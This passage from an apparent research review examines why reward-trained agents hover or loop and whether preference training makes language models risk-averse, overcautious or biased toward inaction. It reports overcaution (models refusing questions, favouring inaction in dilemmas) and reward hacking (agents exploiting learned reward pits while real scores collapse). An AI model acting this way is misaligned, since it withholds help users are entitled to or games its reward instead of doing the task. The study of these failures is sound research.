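Real raters have caused a similar problem by trying to encourage progress. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on comparisons of 1.7-second clips, along with demonstrations by an expert player. The human annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but this created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. One likely reason is that a short clip can show an agent approaching a door but not that it has already approached it fifty times. If the agent gains more reward by approaching the door than it loses by retreating, it can get more reward by going back and forth than by going through.

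In Pong and Breakout, the annotator valued hitting the ball more than scoring points. The agent sometimes let the ball go past because the restart offered an easy hit. The lunar lander's built-in reward mostly prevents this kind of behavior, because a craft that descends and climbs again loses the reward it gained by descending, and hovering uses fuel without earning reward.

### When the last step is dangerous

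An agent may also hover because finishing is dangerous. Suppose the constant is right, so that hovering is worth 0, a safe landing 5 and a crash −100. A risk-neutral lander should land only if its chance of crashing is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. A beginner that crashes in 10% of its attempts should therefore hover, but then it never gets the practice that would make it safer.

Risk aversion makes some better pilots hover too. A lander that crashes 2% of the time averages 2.9 points per landing attempt, so it should land if it is risk-neutral. If it has CARA utility with α = 0.02 per point, its certainty equivalent for landing is about −1.7 points, so it hovers. It would land if a safe landing earned a little more than 7 points.

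At α = 0.05, no reward for landing is large enough to make the agent try it. The agent minimises the average of exp(−αX), which is 1 if it hovers. If it tries to land, the chance of a crash alone adds 0.02 × exp(5), or about 3, to the average, and a larger reward for landing can't reduce that. By contrast, a risk-neutral agent that hovers because it scores a crash very low will always try to land if the reward is large enough.

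Ibarz and colleagues saw an aversion to danger in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a building full of traps. Their annotator tried to guide the agent by punishing deaths, which the game's own score does not do, and the agent became passive. The punishment lowered the reward for dying, which is enough to explain the passivity even if the annotator did not dislike gambles. Labelling mistakes also contributed to the agent's poor score, and the researchers had only one run with human labels to examine.

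### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stop because its planner finds no safe way forward, however large the reward for arriving. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. They observed that once a crowd becomes complex enough, existing planners classify every path forward as unsafe. According to *Frozone* (2020), the robot then halts or moves back and forth indefinitely, and may be hit anyway.

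Uncertainty can make a cautious agent hover. Suppose three people are walking towards a robot in a corridor 6 metres wide. If the robot can predict each person's position to within a band 1 metre wide, the bands leave 3 metres free. A few seconds further ahead, the bands might be 2 metres wide and fill the corridor. The robot then has no path that is safe against every predicted position, even though the people can't occupy all those positions at once. This is a form of robust control with too large a set of possible models, and better predictions would shrink the set.

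But perfect predictions of each person would not always solve the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. Their predicted paths, even if exact, leave no gap, so the robot tries to go round them, even if they would have moved apart to let it through. Trautman argues that the planner's main mistake is treating people as moving obstacles that never react. He built a model that predicts the movements of the people and the robot together, including how they make room for each other.

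Trautman tested this in a university dining hall at peak hours, in a study of 488 runs. His best cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one case, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. Refusing every risky path can therefore make a robot more dangerous, because stopping or swerving in a crowd is also risky.

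Modelling cooperation has two main drawbacks. The first is the amount of computation it takes. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), methods that plan by sampling possible joint movements need on the order of 2^(2nT) samples to cover n people or robots over T steps. With five steps, each extra person multiplies that number by about 1,000. The second is that the robot may rely on a person to step aside when that person is looking at a phone. *Frozone* aims to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming that people cooperate. *L2B* (2020) instead has the robot address pedestrians to clear a path, which shifts some of the inconvenience to them.

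### Telling the causes apart

Agents that hover for different reasons should respond differently to changes in the task. The experimenter would need to retrain the agent, or let it plan again, after each of these changes:

| Change | Reward per step too high | Dangerous last step | No path that the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard, with a crash-proof pad or an empty corridor | Still hovers | Finishes | Finishes |
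| Continue the episode to a fixed length after the agent finishes | Finishes | Still hovers | Still frozen |
| Greatly raise the reward for finishing | Finishes if it discounts the future | Finishes unless it is strongly risk-averse | Still frozen |

Removing the hazard is the most useful first step, because an agent that still won't land when landing is safe cannot be avoiding risk. The experimenter can then add up the learned reward over one loop or a few seconds of hovering. If the total is positive and episodes can end early, the agent has an incentive not to finish.

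A reward pit can remain even when the hazard is removed and the episode length is fixed. The experimenter can detect one by comparing the reward for circling with the reward for finishing over the same number of steps. If circling earns more, the learned reward favours it. If finishing earns more, the agent may not have discovered how to finish.

Subtracting a small amount from the reward at every step is a poor test, because a time penalty also pushes a crash-averse agent towards the ground.

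### What the remedies cost

Christiano and colleagues made episodes effectively fixed in length or continuous, because the end of an episode can reveal the task even to an agent that can't see the reward. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued, and the robot had to learn a penalty for falling. Fixed lengths also make any constant added to each step's reward irrelevant. A lander that touches down early spends the remaining steps on the pad, and raters can compare resting there with hovering.

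But the replacement penalty has to be large enough. Ibarz and colleagues also hid the ends of games from their agents, including in Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine that must surface periodically. Their agents never learned to surface, because the extra time to shoot enemies outweighed the small penalty for losing the game.

Another option is to let episodes end early but extend the clips with steps after the end that always score 0. Suppose one 25-step clip shows a craft that hovers for four steps, lands on the fifth and then rests, while another shows only hovering. The original reward gives them totals of 5.4 and 2.5, so the model predicts that raters choose hovering about 5% of the time. Subtracting 0.2 from each step before the end changes the totals to 4.4 and −2.5 and lowers the prediction to 0.1%. A few hundred comparisons could distinguish these rates.

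If raters chose hovering 5% of the time, however, the fit would favour the original reward, which makes the agent hover forever. Under that reward, the landing clip scores above 25 steps of hovering but not above several hundred. In their 2023 simulations, Knox and colleagues found that adding steps after the end of an episode moved the best action's score in each state closer to 0, but didn't bring it to 0. They warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

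Raters could compare whole episodes instead. The constant adds ten times as much to a 500-step hover as to a 50-step landing, so the choice between them helps reveal it. It also matters less whether raters judge by summed reward or by regret, because the two predict the same choice when both episodes start in the same state, end, and involve no chance. But whole episodes take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and that beyond a short minimum, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length.

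A time penalty needs no extra labels, but the designer has to choose its size. In the first table, a penalty of 0.3 made the lander crash. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) considered making every human reward negative but rejected the idea because it assumes that every way of ending the episode is good. If failure is closer than the goal, an agent trained only to end the episode will probably choose failure.

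They also tried a different remedy, sending an agent that reached the goal back to the start so it could keep earning rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 agents learned the route well, and 18 of them could also reach the goal from all ten positions tested off that route. When the researchers blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way. No agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did. Lowering the discount factor therefore prevents loops, but the agent learns less about the goal.

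Restarts may not be enough in large tasks, which usually need algorithms that concentrate on situations near the agent's current one. When Knox and Stone used such an algorithm, the agents reached the goal far less often, even with restarts. The researchers suspect that generous rewards made familiar places look better than unexplored ones.

Fresh comparisons during training are the main defence against reward pits and other loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels. Their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. With continuing labels, an annotator can mark down a useless loop soon after it appears. The full schedule took 6,800 comparisons per agent, or about nine hours at the researchers' estimate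 of 750 an hour. New labels can also widen the gap between landing and hovering, but they still cannot determine the constant if the clips are all equally long and never extend past the end of an episode.

When the last step is dangerous, the best remedy is to make the agent better at it. Demonstrations can help an agent past the stage where avoiding the step is sensible. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents of Ibarz and colleagues made no progress from comparisons alone but did with demonstrations. Demonstrations require an expert, however, and the agent may copy the expert's weaknesses. In the driving game Enduro, where the trained agents outperformed the expert, demonstrations lowered their scores. A designer can also raise the reward for landing, but a lander that is no more skilled will then attempt more landings and crash more often.

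## Does preference training make language models avoid gambles?

A chatbot can't earn extra reward by hovering, so if it turns down good bets, the more likely causes are the reward itself, the starting model and the other stages of training. The most striking evidence that alignment makes models avoid gambles comes from models trained to copy good answers, without a reward fitted to comparisons. A study that tested the comparison stage separately found no systematic effect.

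### Tuning a model on good answers

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tuned four copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model with little safety training. They used a public set of about 180 questions that test whether an assistant is harmless, helpful and honest. Each question comes with a good answer and a bad one. If a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer declines to help. They trained one copy on all three kinds of question and each of the others on a single kind.

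The researchers then asked each copy 180 times whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. The copy tuned on all three kinds answered "risk-averse" 98% of the time. They also gave each copy $10 and let it bet any part of the money, with an even chance of doubling the bet or losing it. The original model bet $6.98 on average, and the fully tuned copy bet $1.82.

This bet is a poor measure of risk aversion because it is exactly fair. An agent with concave utility should stake nothing, a risk-neutral agent has no preference about the amount, and a risk-seeking agent should stake everything. The copy tuned only on harmlessness staked exactly $5 every time, which looks more like a habit of picking the middle amount than an attitude to risk.

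*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the study, uses better bets. In one, the model loses its stake 67% of the time and otherwise wins 2.5 times that amount. The average gain is 15.5 cents per dollar staked, so a risk-neutral agent should stake everything. Another task offers six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest pays 28 either way, and the riskiest pays 2 or 70.

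| Task | Mistral before tuning | Mistral after tuning on all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, by its own rating (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Stake out of $10 in the favourable bet | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Stake out of $100 in the favourable bet | $58.75 | $0 |
| Choice among six gambles (1 is safest, 6 is riskiest) | 4.05 | 2 |
| Allocation to a stock fund instead of Treasury bonds (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

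Both results imply a value of α for a CARA agent. In the favourable bet, such an agent stakes about 0.059/α dollars, so the average stakes imply an α of about 0.011 before tuning and 0.057 after it. Among the six gambles, the fourth pays 16 or 52, and a CARA agent picks it if α is between about 0.017 and 0.023. The second pays 24 or 36, and the agent picks it if α is between 0.039 and 0.12. The two tasks give fairly similar estimates, and both suggest that the tuned copy was several times as risk-averse as the original.

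The agreement does not hold at larger stakes. A CARA agent would stake the same number of dollars whether it had $10 or $100. The original model instead staked roughly the same share of its money, as many people might. The tuned copy staked less when it had more, which fits neither pattern. An α estimated from the small bet would have predicted that the tuned copy would stake about $1 out of $100, close to the actual $0, but the same method would have been wrong by a factor of ten for the original model.

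The tuning clearly made Mistral more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The data also contain a bad answer to each question, but they did not fit a reward to these pairs. Chatbots usually go through supervised fine-tuning before any reward model is involved. The experiment shows that a few dozen polite and careful answers of each kind can change how a model bets, but not whether a reward learned from preferences would do the same.

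The researchers also told each model to act as if it were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The fully tuned copy staked nothing in the favourable bet under all three instructions, which they interpret as a lasting bias towards risk aversion. But its allocation to stocks barely changed either, at 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 out of 10, so it did not respond to requests for more caution. The copy tuned only on harmlessness staked $9.00 when told to be risk-loving, compared with the original model's $8.16. The fully tuned copy's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. The tuning may have damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers could check this by tuning another copy on the same number of good answers to unrelated questions, such as requests for recipes.

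### Five models and a forecast

The later version's main result is that raising a model's ethics score by 10 percentage points lowers its risk-taking by 2 to 8%. An 8% drop means the model stakes about 81 cents less of its $10. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed 50 models, but this estimate comes from the five they tuned: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

The researchers fitted a line relating the change in each model's ethics score to the change in its choices. Each model contributed 500 trials, but the line was fitted to only five different changes in ethics score. Mistral's average score rose from 51% to 98%. GPT-4o started at 94%, so its score could hardly rise, and its choices hardly changed. The slope therefore depends heavily on Mistral. Across the wider survey, models with better safety ratings also tended to be more risk-averse, but the ratings explained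 only about 9% of the variation in the two tasks with figures in the text.

Both versions also report that Mistral's average "investment score" fell from 0.124 to 0.001. This score is based on the model's answers about companies' investment plans, not on its own bets. The researchers gave it transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls and asked how each company planned to change its capital spending. They counted "increase substantially" as 1, "increase" as 0.5, and decreases as the corresponding negative numbers. They counted both "no change" and "no information is provided" as 0.

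If the original model had answered "increase" for a quarter of the passages and "no change" for the rest, its score would have been 0.125. The tuned copy's score of 0.001 could mean that it predicted no change, or that it nearly always answered that the text contained no information. The second answer is a form of abstention and does not necessarily imply a pessimistic forecast for investment. The original model's scores were almost uncorrelated with those of the tuned copies, so tuning did more than shift the same forecasts downwards.

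### Separating the stages of training

A closer test of preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and it defines the reward of an answer as

β ln [p(answer) / p₀(answer)]

where p is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer and p₀ is the probability under the starting model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In theory, this has the same solution as fitting a reward to the comparisons and then maximising it under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

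Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested open models after supervised tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They found that neither DPO nor reinforcement learning systematically changed how the models chose between gambles. Because the conversational and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 7B share a base model, Ge and colleagues suggest that the versions differ mainly because of supervised tuning. That would fit the Mistral result, which also came from supervised tuning.

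This is the most relevant evidence on preference training, but it is limited. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, presented in different ways, which may be too few to reveal a modest change in risk aversion. Developers of open models often use comparisons made by other AI models, which may not reflect people's attitudes to risk. Ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers also rarely concern gambles, so DPO might change a model's choices on topics these tests don't cover.

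In the study's main comparison, Ge and colleagues measured how closely the choices of 20 language models and 360 people matched those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the correlation was at least 0.86 for reasoning models and below 0.5 for conversational ones. Inconsistent choices can also lower this correlation, so the gap doesn't show that conversational models are more risk-averse.

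The researchers fitted a utility function for gains, u(x) = x^σ, to each model's choices. A σ below 1 means risk aversion. With the odds stated outright, σ was between 0.81 and 0.87 for the leading reasoning models, between 0.79 and 0.93 for the conversational models, and 0.87 for people. The two kinds of model had similar attitudes to risk, but the conversational models were less consistent, and their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the question described gains or losses.

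Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, also compared models from different stages of training. They gave six small models a 13-question survey that financial planners use, and all six scored in the "average" band for risk tolerance. Within that band, scores fell slightly after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 27.8 to 25.6, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 26.9 to 22.7. Instruction tuning of released models commonly combines supervised training on example answers with preference training, so either could have caused the decline. The prompt had a much larger effect. The tuned Qwen scored 15.9 when asked to be cautious and 44.6 when asked to be aggressive.

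Wang and colleagues describe a third group of models as aligned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The group appears to consist of a mathematics model and a model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, so its results provide little evidence about human preferences.

They also asked the models to choose between pairs of lotteries and tried to predict the choices with many kinds of utility function, including CARA. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of the instruction-tuned Llama, 70% of those of the untuned one, and 60% of those of the model trained on another model's reasoning. Guessing would give about 50%, so an estimate of α for the last model would mean very little. Instruction tuning seems to have made choices more regular, but the best-fitting functions were often not concave, so regular choices were not always risk-averse.

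Preference training can teach a language model an attitude to risk if the comparisons reflect one. Wang and colleagues labelled pairs of lotteries according to a chosen utility function, and models trained on those labels with DPO learned to follow it, whether it was risk-averse or risk-seeking. However, most preference comparisons are not choices between gambles.

### Cautious bids in the St. Petersburg game

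Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked whether models that make cautious bets do so for human-like reasons. They used the St. Petersburg game, a famous puzzle about expected value. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible length adds $1 to the expected value:

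½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play, and so would most of the models. With moderate randomness in their answers, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite maximum price, and the median was $10. A CARA agent would pay about that much if α were 0.001 per dollar, and about $7 if α were 0.01. On this evidence alone, most of the models look risk-averse.

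The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21. In this version, 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value, as a risk-neutral agent would. So at least 12 models must have bid $10 or less for the unlimited game and $21 for the limited one. No attitude to risk can justify this, because the unlimited game pays at least as much however the coin falls. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 would pay about $7 for either game. The models may have bid the expected value when they could calculate a finite one and otherwise given a number that sounded reasonable. Huang and colleagues suggest learned conventions about reasonable answers as one possible source of the low bids.

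Stating the player's wealth also made many models less cautious. When the prompt said that the player had $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models would pay nearly all of it for one game. Another ten hardly responded to the difference in wealth, or responded in ways the researchers did not consider human-like. The researchers based their standard for human-like responses on earlier studies of people and did not test the same prompts on human participants. A risk-averse model could also fail this standard, since the bid of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) should not change with wealth.

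In three pairs of Qwen models, the instruction-tuned model bid less than its counterpart in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in only five. This agrees with the small decline that Wang and colleagues found on their questionnaire. But in 30 of 42 cases, both models' responses to changes in the game fell into the same category. Tuning mostly made the bids smaller without making them more coherent. One of the pairs may not be a before-and-after comparison, because the supposed base model lacks the "Base" label that the other two carry.

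### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because some ask models to describe an attitude toward risk and others ask them to make choices. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) did both with 400 fictional people. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. The model was then told to play each person and choose between gambles and sure amounts. The exponent fitted to its choices for gains was 1.22 for both sexes, which is risk-seeking, even though it had classified most of the women as risk-averse. With that exponent, and ignoring any distortion of probabilities, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $57.

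By Liu and colleagues' estimates, OLMo 2 7B, the other model they tested, was almost risk-neutral. With its exponent of about 1.005, the same gamble is worth almost exactly $50. This doesn't support their conclusion that OLMo also has a strong tendency to take risks. The prompt stated the expected value of each gamble, so OLMo may simply have compared the sure amounts with that number. A prompt that leaves the calculation to the model could give a different result.

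Small changes in the question can also alter how a model describes its own attitude to risk. In the 2024 version of the Mistral study, the copies tuned only on harmlessness or only on helpfulness nearly always answered that they were risk-neutral. In the 2025 version, they always answered that they were risk-averse. In 2024 the models were asked for their attitude "as an investor but not a language model Assistant", while the 2025 prompt omitted this phrase and defined the three attitudes. The two versions also name different Mistral models as their starting models, so the wording may not fully explain the change.

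Even the same choices can produce very different estimates of risk aversion. Ge and colleagues fitted their human participants' choices with two similar formulas that differ in how they treat losses. One gave an exponent of 0.87 and the other 0.04, although they fitted the data about equally well. Based on the exponent alone, an even chance of $100 is worth $45 under the first formula and far less than a cent under the second. The researchers attribute the gap to parameters that they could not separate using the data. A study that reports only one fitted number can therefore mislead, especially if it doesn't show how well the formula predicts new choices.

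Finally, language models differ in their attitudes to risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) estimated these attitudes from choices in a game with coloured boxes. It found that GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and another OpenAI model were strongly risk-seeking. Chatbot companies routinely use preference training, so if it had a strong and uniform effect on attitudes to risk, these models should at least lean in the same direction.

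### Confidence as a second test

Answering a factual question is also a gamble if a wrong answer is worse than an admission of ignorance. There is some evidence that comparisons push models towards boldness in this case. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people's choices in preference datasets were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tended to favour answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality.

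Training can magnify a slight bias of this kind. Suppose raters choose the confident wording of an answer over a hedged one 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the confident wording a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the starting model uses each wording half the time and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the confident wording by exp(0.41/0.1), or nearly 60. The trained model uses it about 98% of the time.

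A model might sound bold because raters find hedged prose tedious, even if its reward encodes no attitude to risk. A researcher could test for this by having a reward model score confident and hedged versions of two doubtful answers, one about film trivia and one about the dose of a drug. If the reward takes account of the stakes, it should favour hedging more in the answer about the drug.

Models can also respond to stakes by refusing to answer. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with stated scores for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 8 and a refusal scores 0, a model that is right with probability p expects

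p − 8(1 − p) = 9p − 8

If a wrong answer loses eight times as many points as a right one earns, a risk-neutral model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 89%. If a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, it should answer whenever that chance is above 1/9, or about 11%. Each question had four options, so even a random guess would be worthwhile under the second rule, since it has a 25% chance of being right.

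The 2024 models responded only weakly to these incentives. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never help. On graduate-level science questions, the models still refused to answer only 6 to 42% of the time. When Wu and colleagues offered them a gamble with the same scores but no question, they refused 93 to 99% of the time. A test using only gambles would have made the models look far more careful than they were when answering questions.

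The models also refused some questions when there was no penalty for guessing wrong. In the settings where the penalty was small, their average results fell slightly when they were told the scores. A single level of risk aversion can't explain why they answered too readily when the penalty was large and too cautiously when it was small.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the models could do each part of the task but struggled to combine them, so they used separate prompts for the answer, the model's confidence in it and the decision to answer or refuse. When each error carried an 8-point penalty, this raised GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.2 to −0.05, still slightly below the 0 it would have scored by refusing every question. When the penalty was small, the separate prompts lowered average scores a little because the models refused too often.

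One sampled answer shows why a refusal is hard to interpret. The model was 95% confident, so answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 points, but it refused, saying that the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. A CARA agent would also refuse if its α were above about 0.17 per point. But the model hadn't weighed the loss by its probability, so it probably refused because it skipped that calculation. A model might also refuse because it favours inaction in general, as some models do in moral dilemmas. Wu and colleagues did not test the models before preference training, so their results don't show whether that training made refusals more or less common.

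## Do preference-trained language models favour doing nothing?

A language model that turns down bets may be averse to risk, or it may favour doing nothing. People have a related tendency, called omission bias, to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that causes a serious reaction in 5 children out of 10,000, even though the disease would do the same harm to 10. In moral dilemmas, chatbots from around 2024 favoured inaction more than people did. One experiment traces this to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which usually includes learning from preferences but also other steps.

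### Chatbots and people in the same dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 situations. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

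In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain the difference.

In the other nine situations, the models looked more altruistic than people overall, but the difference came from questions where altruism meant carrying on as before. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, for instance quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A test with only the second kind of question would have found them almost perfectly altruistic. Averaged over both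 kinds, the models picked the altruistic option about 75% of the time and inaction about 75% of the time. The two preferences seem to have been about equally strong, so they cancelled out when they conflicted.

The second study, with 474 people, phrased the same choices in several logically equivalent ways. The models again favoured inaction, and most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. For example, if you are in an important remote meeting and your roommate needs help, someone who would help answers "yes" to "Do you leave the meeting?" and "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting?". A model that answers "no" to both advises you to stay in the first case and to leave in the second.

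The third study compared the models with 491 people on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Both biases appeared again. Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues registered their plans for the second and third studies in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the biases by trying many analyses.

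### Three versions of Llama

The fourth study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The base version had only learned to predict text. Meta had tuned the second to work as a chatbot, and other researchers had tuned the third, called Centaur, to reproduce people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no".

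All three versions share the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't account for the difference. Centaur had also been tuned further, so tuning in itself does not produce the biases. That leaves something specific to chat tuning. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. He added that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such biases. This is plausible, since a rater who sees the answer to only one version of a question can't tell that the model would contradict itself on the other.

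But the comparison doesn't show that a preference-learned reward caused the biases, because chat tuning usually also includes supervised training and extra safety data. Supervised training alone made Ouyang and colleagues' Mistral model more cautious about bets, so it could have caused these biases too.

The base model is also an imperfect control. Models without chat tuning often answer direct questions erratically, and a model that answered at random would say "yes" and "no" equally often and so show no bias. Centaur is better in this respect, but it was trained to answer as people do, and people hardly lean towards "no". The evidence would be much stronger if a base model's answers clearly depended on the details of each dilemma but showed neither bias.

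Research on other biases gives pretraining a larger role. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and trained each on its own set of instructions and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, including a preference for the status quo. The tuned models' patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instructions. They suggest that pretraining leaves latent biases, which later tuning modifies.

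Both results could be true of omission bias. Pretraining might give Llama a preference for inaction that appears only after chat tuning teaches the model to give advice. If so, training on the same preference comparisons might produce a strong bias in one model and almost none in another. But Itzhak and colleagues trained their models on instructions, so they did not test what comparisons add.

A better test would use open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training, as Ge and colleagues did to study choices between gambles. A researcher could give each copy the same dilemmas and see whether the preference for inaction appears after supervised training or only after preference training. The test would need to be repeated with several pretrained models, because the choice of pretrained model mattered so much in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment.

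### The injured deer

How often a model recommends inaction is a poor measure of omission bias, because inaction is sometimes the better choice. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about every dilemma twice, swapping what happens if the model does nothing. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to euthanise it.

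In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend euthanise the deer. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. If the driver does nothing, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. A model that answers only according to what happens to the deer should therefore say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias.

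A simple model explains when the bias will show. Let v be how much better the model rates a quick death than continued suffering, and let k be the extra cost it puts on acting. It acts in the first version if v > k and in the second if −v > k. It therefore does nothing in both versions if

−k ≤ v ≤ k

The bias affects only dilemmas in which the two outcomes are close in value, and the resulting loss, by the model's own valuation, is never more than k. A negative k, meaning the model favours intervening, produces a bias towards action in close cases instead.

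The benchmark consists of close cases. Lee and colleagues started from 680 ambiguous dilemmas, had a language model write the paired versions, and had another model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least two of the philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On these, the eight models in the main test showed omission bias 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% on a random sample of the dilemmas before selection. The rates below therefore overstate how often the bias would affect ordinary advice.

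| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Answering by coin flip would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the smallest Gemma and Llama models were less consistent than chance. In each of the three families, the larger model showed less omission bias. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general rule, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training.

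Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the eight models but by far the most action bias. It changed its preferred outcome between versions in 29% of dilemmas, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. A ranking based on omission bias alone would put Gemini first, even though its judgements depended more on the framing than Llama's did.

Lee and colleagues also tested five other models. GPT-4o chose action twice slightly more often than inaction twice (9% of dilemmas against 6%), as did Grok 4.3 (15% against 12%). GPT-4o was also one of the four models that, as a group, strongly favoured inaction in Cheung and colleagues' study. So a model from such a group can show no preference for inaction in a different set of dilemmas.

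The main test didn't let the models reason before answering. When Lee and colleagues told them to think step by step, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%, so consistent answers rose only from 64% to 72%. Other prompts made things worse. For example, asking for a tentative answer, then the best case against it and then a final answer raised omission bias to 40%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model which first commits to inaction tends to rationalise it.

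All of these are finished chat models, so the results can't show whether preference training made them more or less inclined to do nothing. Lee and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Separating inaction from the word "no"

In both versions of the deer dilemma, "no" means inaction. A model that merely favours the word "no" would therefore get the same score as one that favours doing nothing. Two more questions, in which "yes" means inaction, would tell them apart:

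| Situation | Question | Model that favours inaction | Model that favours "no" | Model that wants a quick death for the deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Will you have your friend euthanise the deer? | No | No | Yes |
| Friend is waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

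Lee and colleagues ask only the first and third questions. Cheung and colleagues also varied the wording and still found a preference for inaction, so the word "no" is probably not the whole explanation. It could still account for part of the rates in the benchmark, perhaps a large part in some models.

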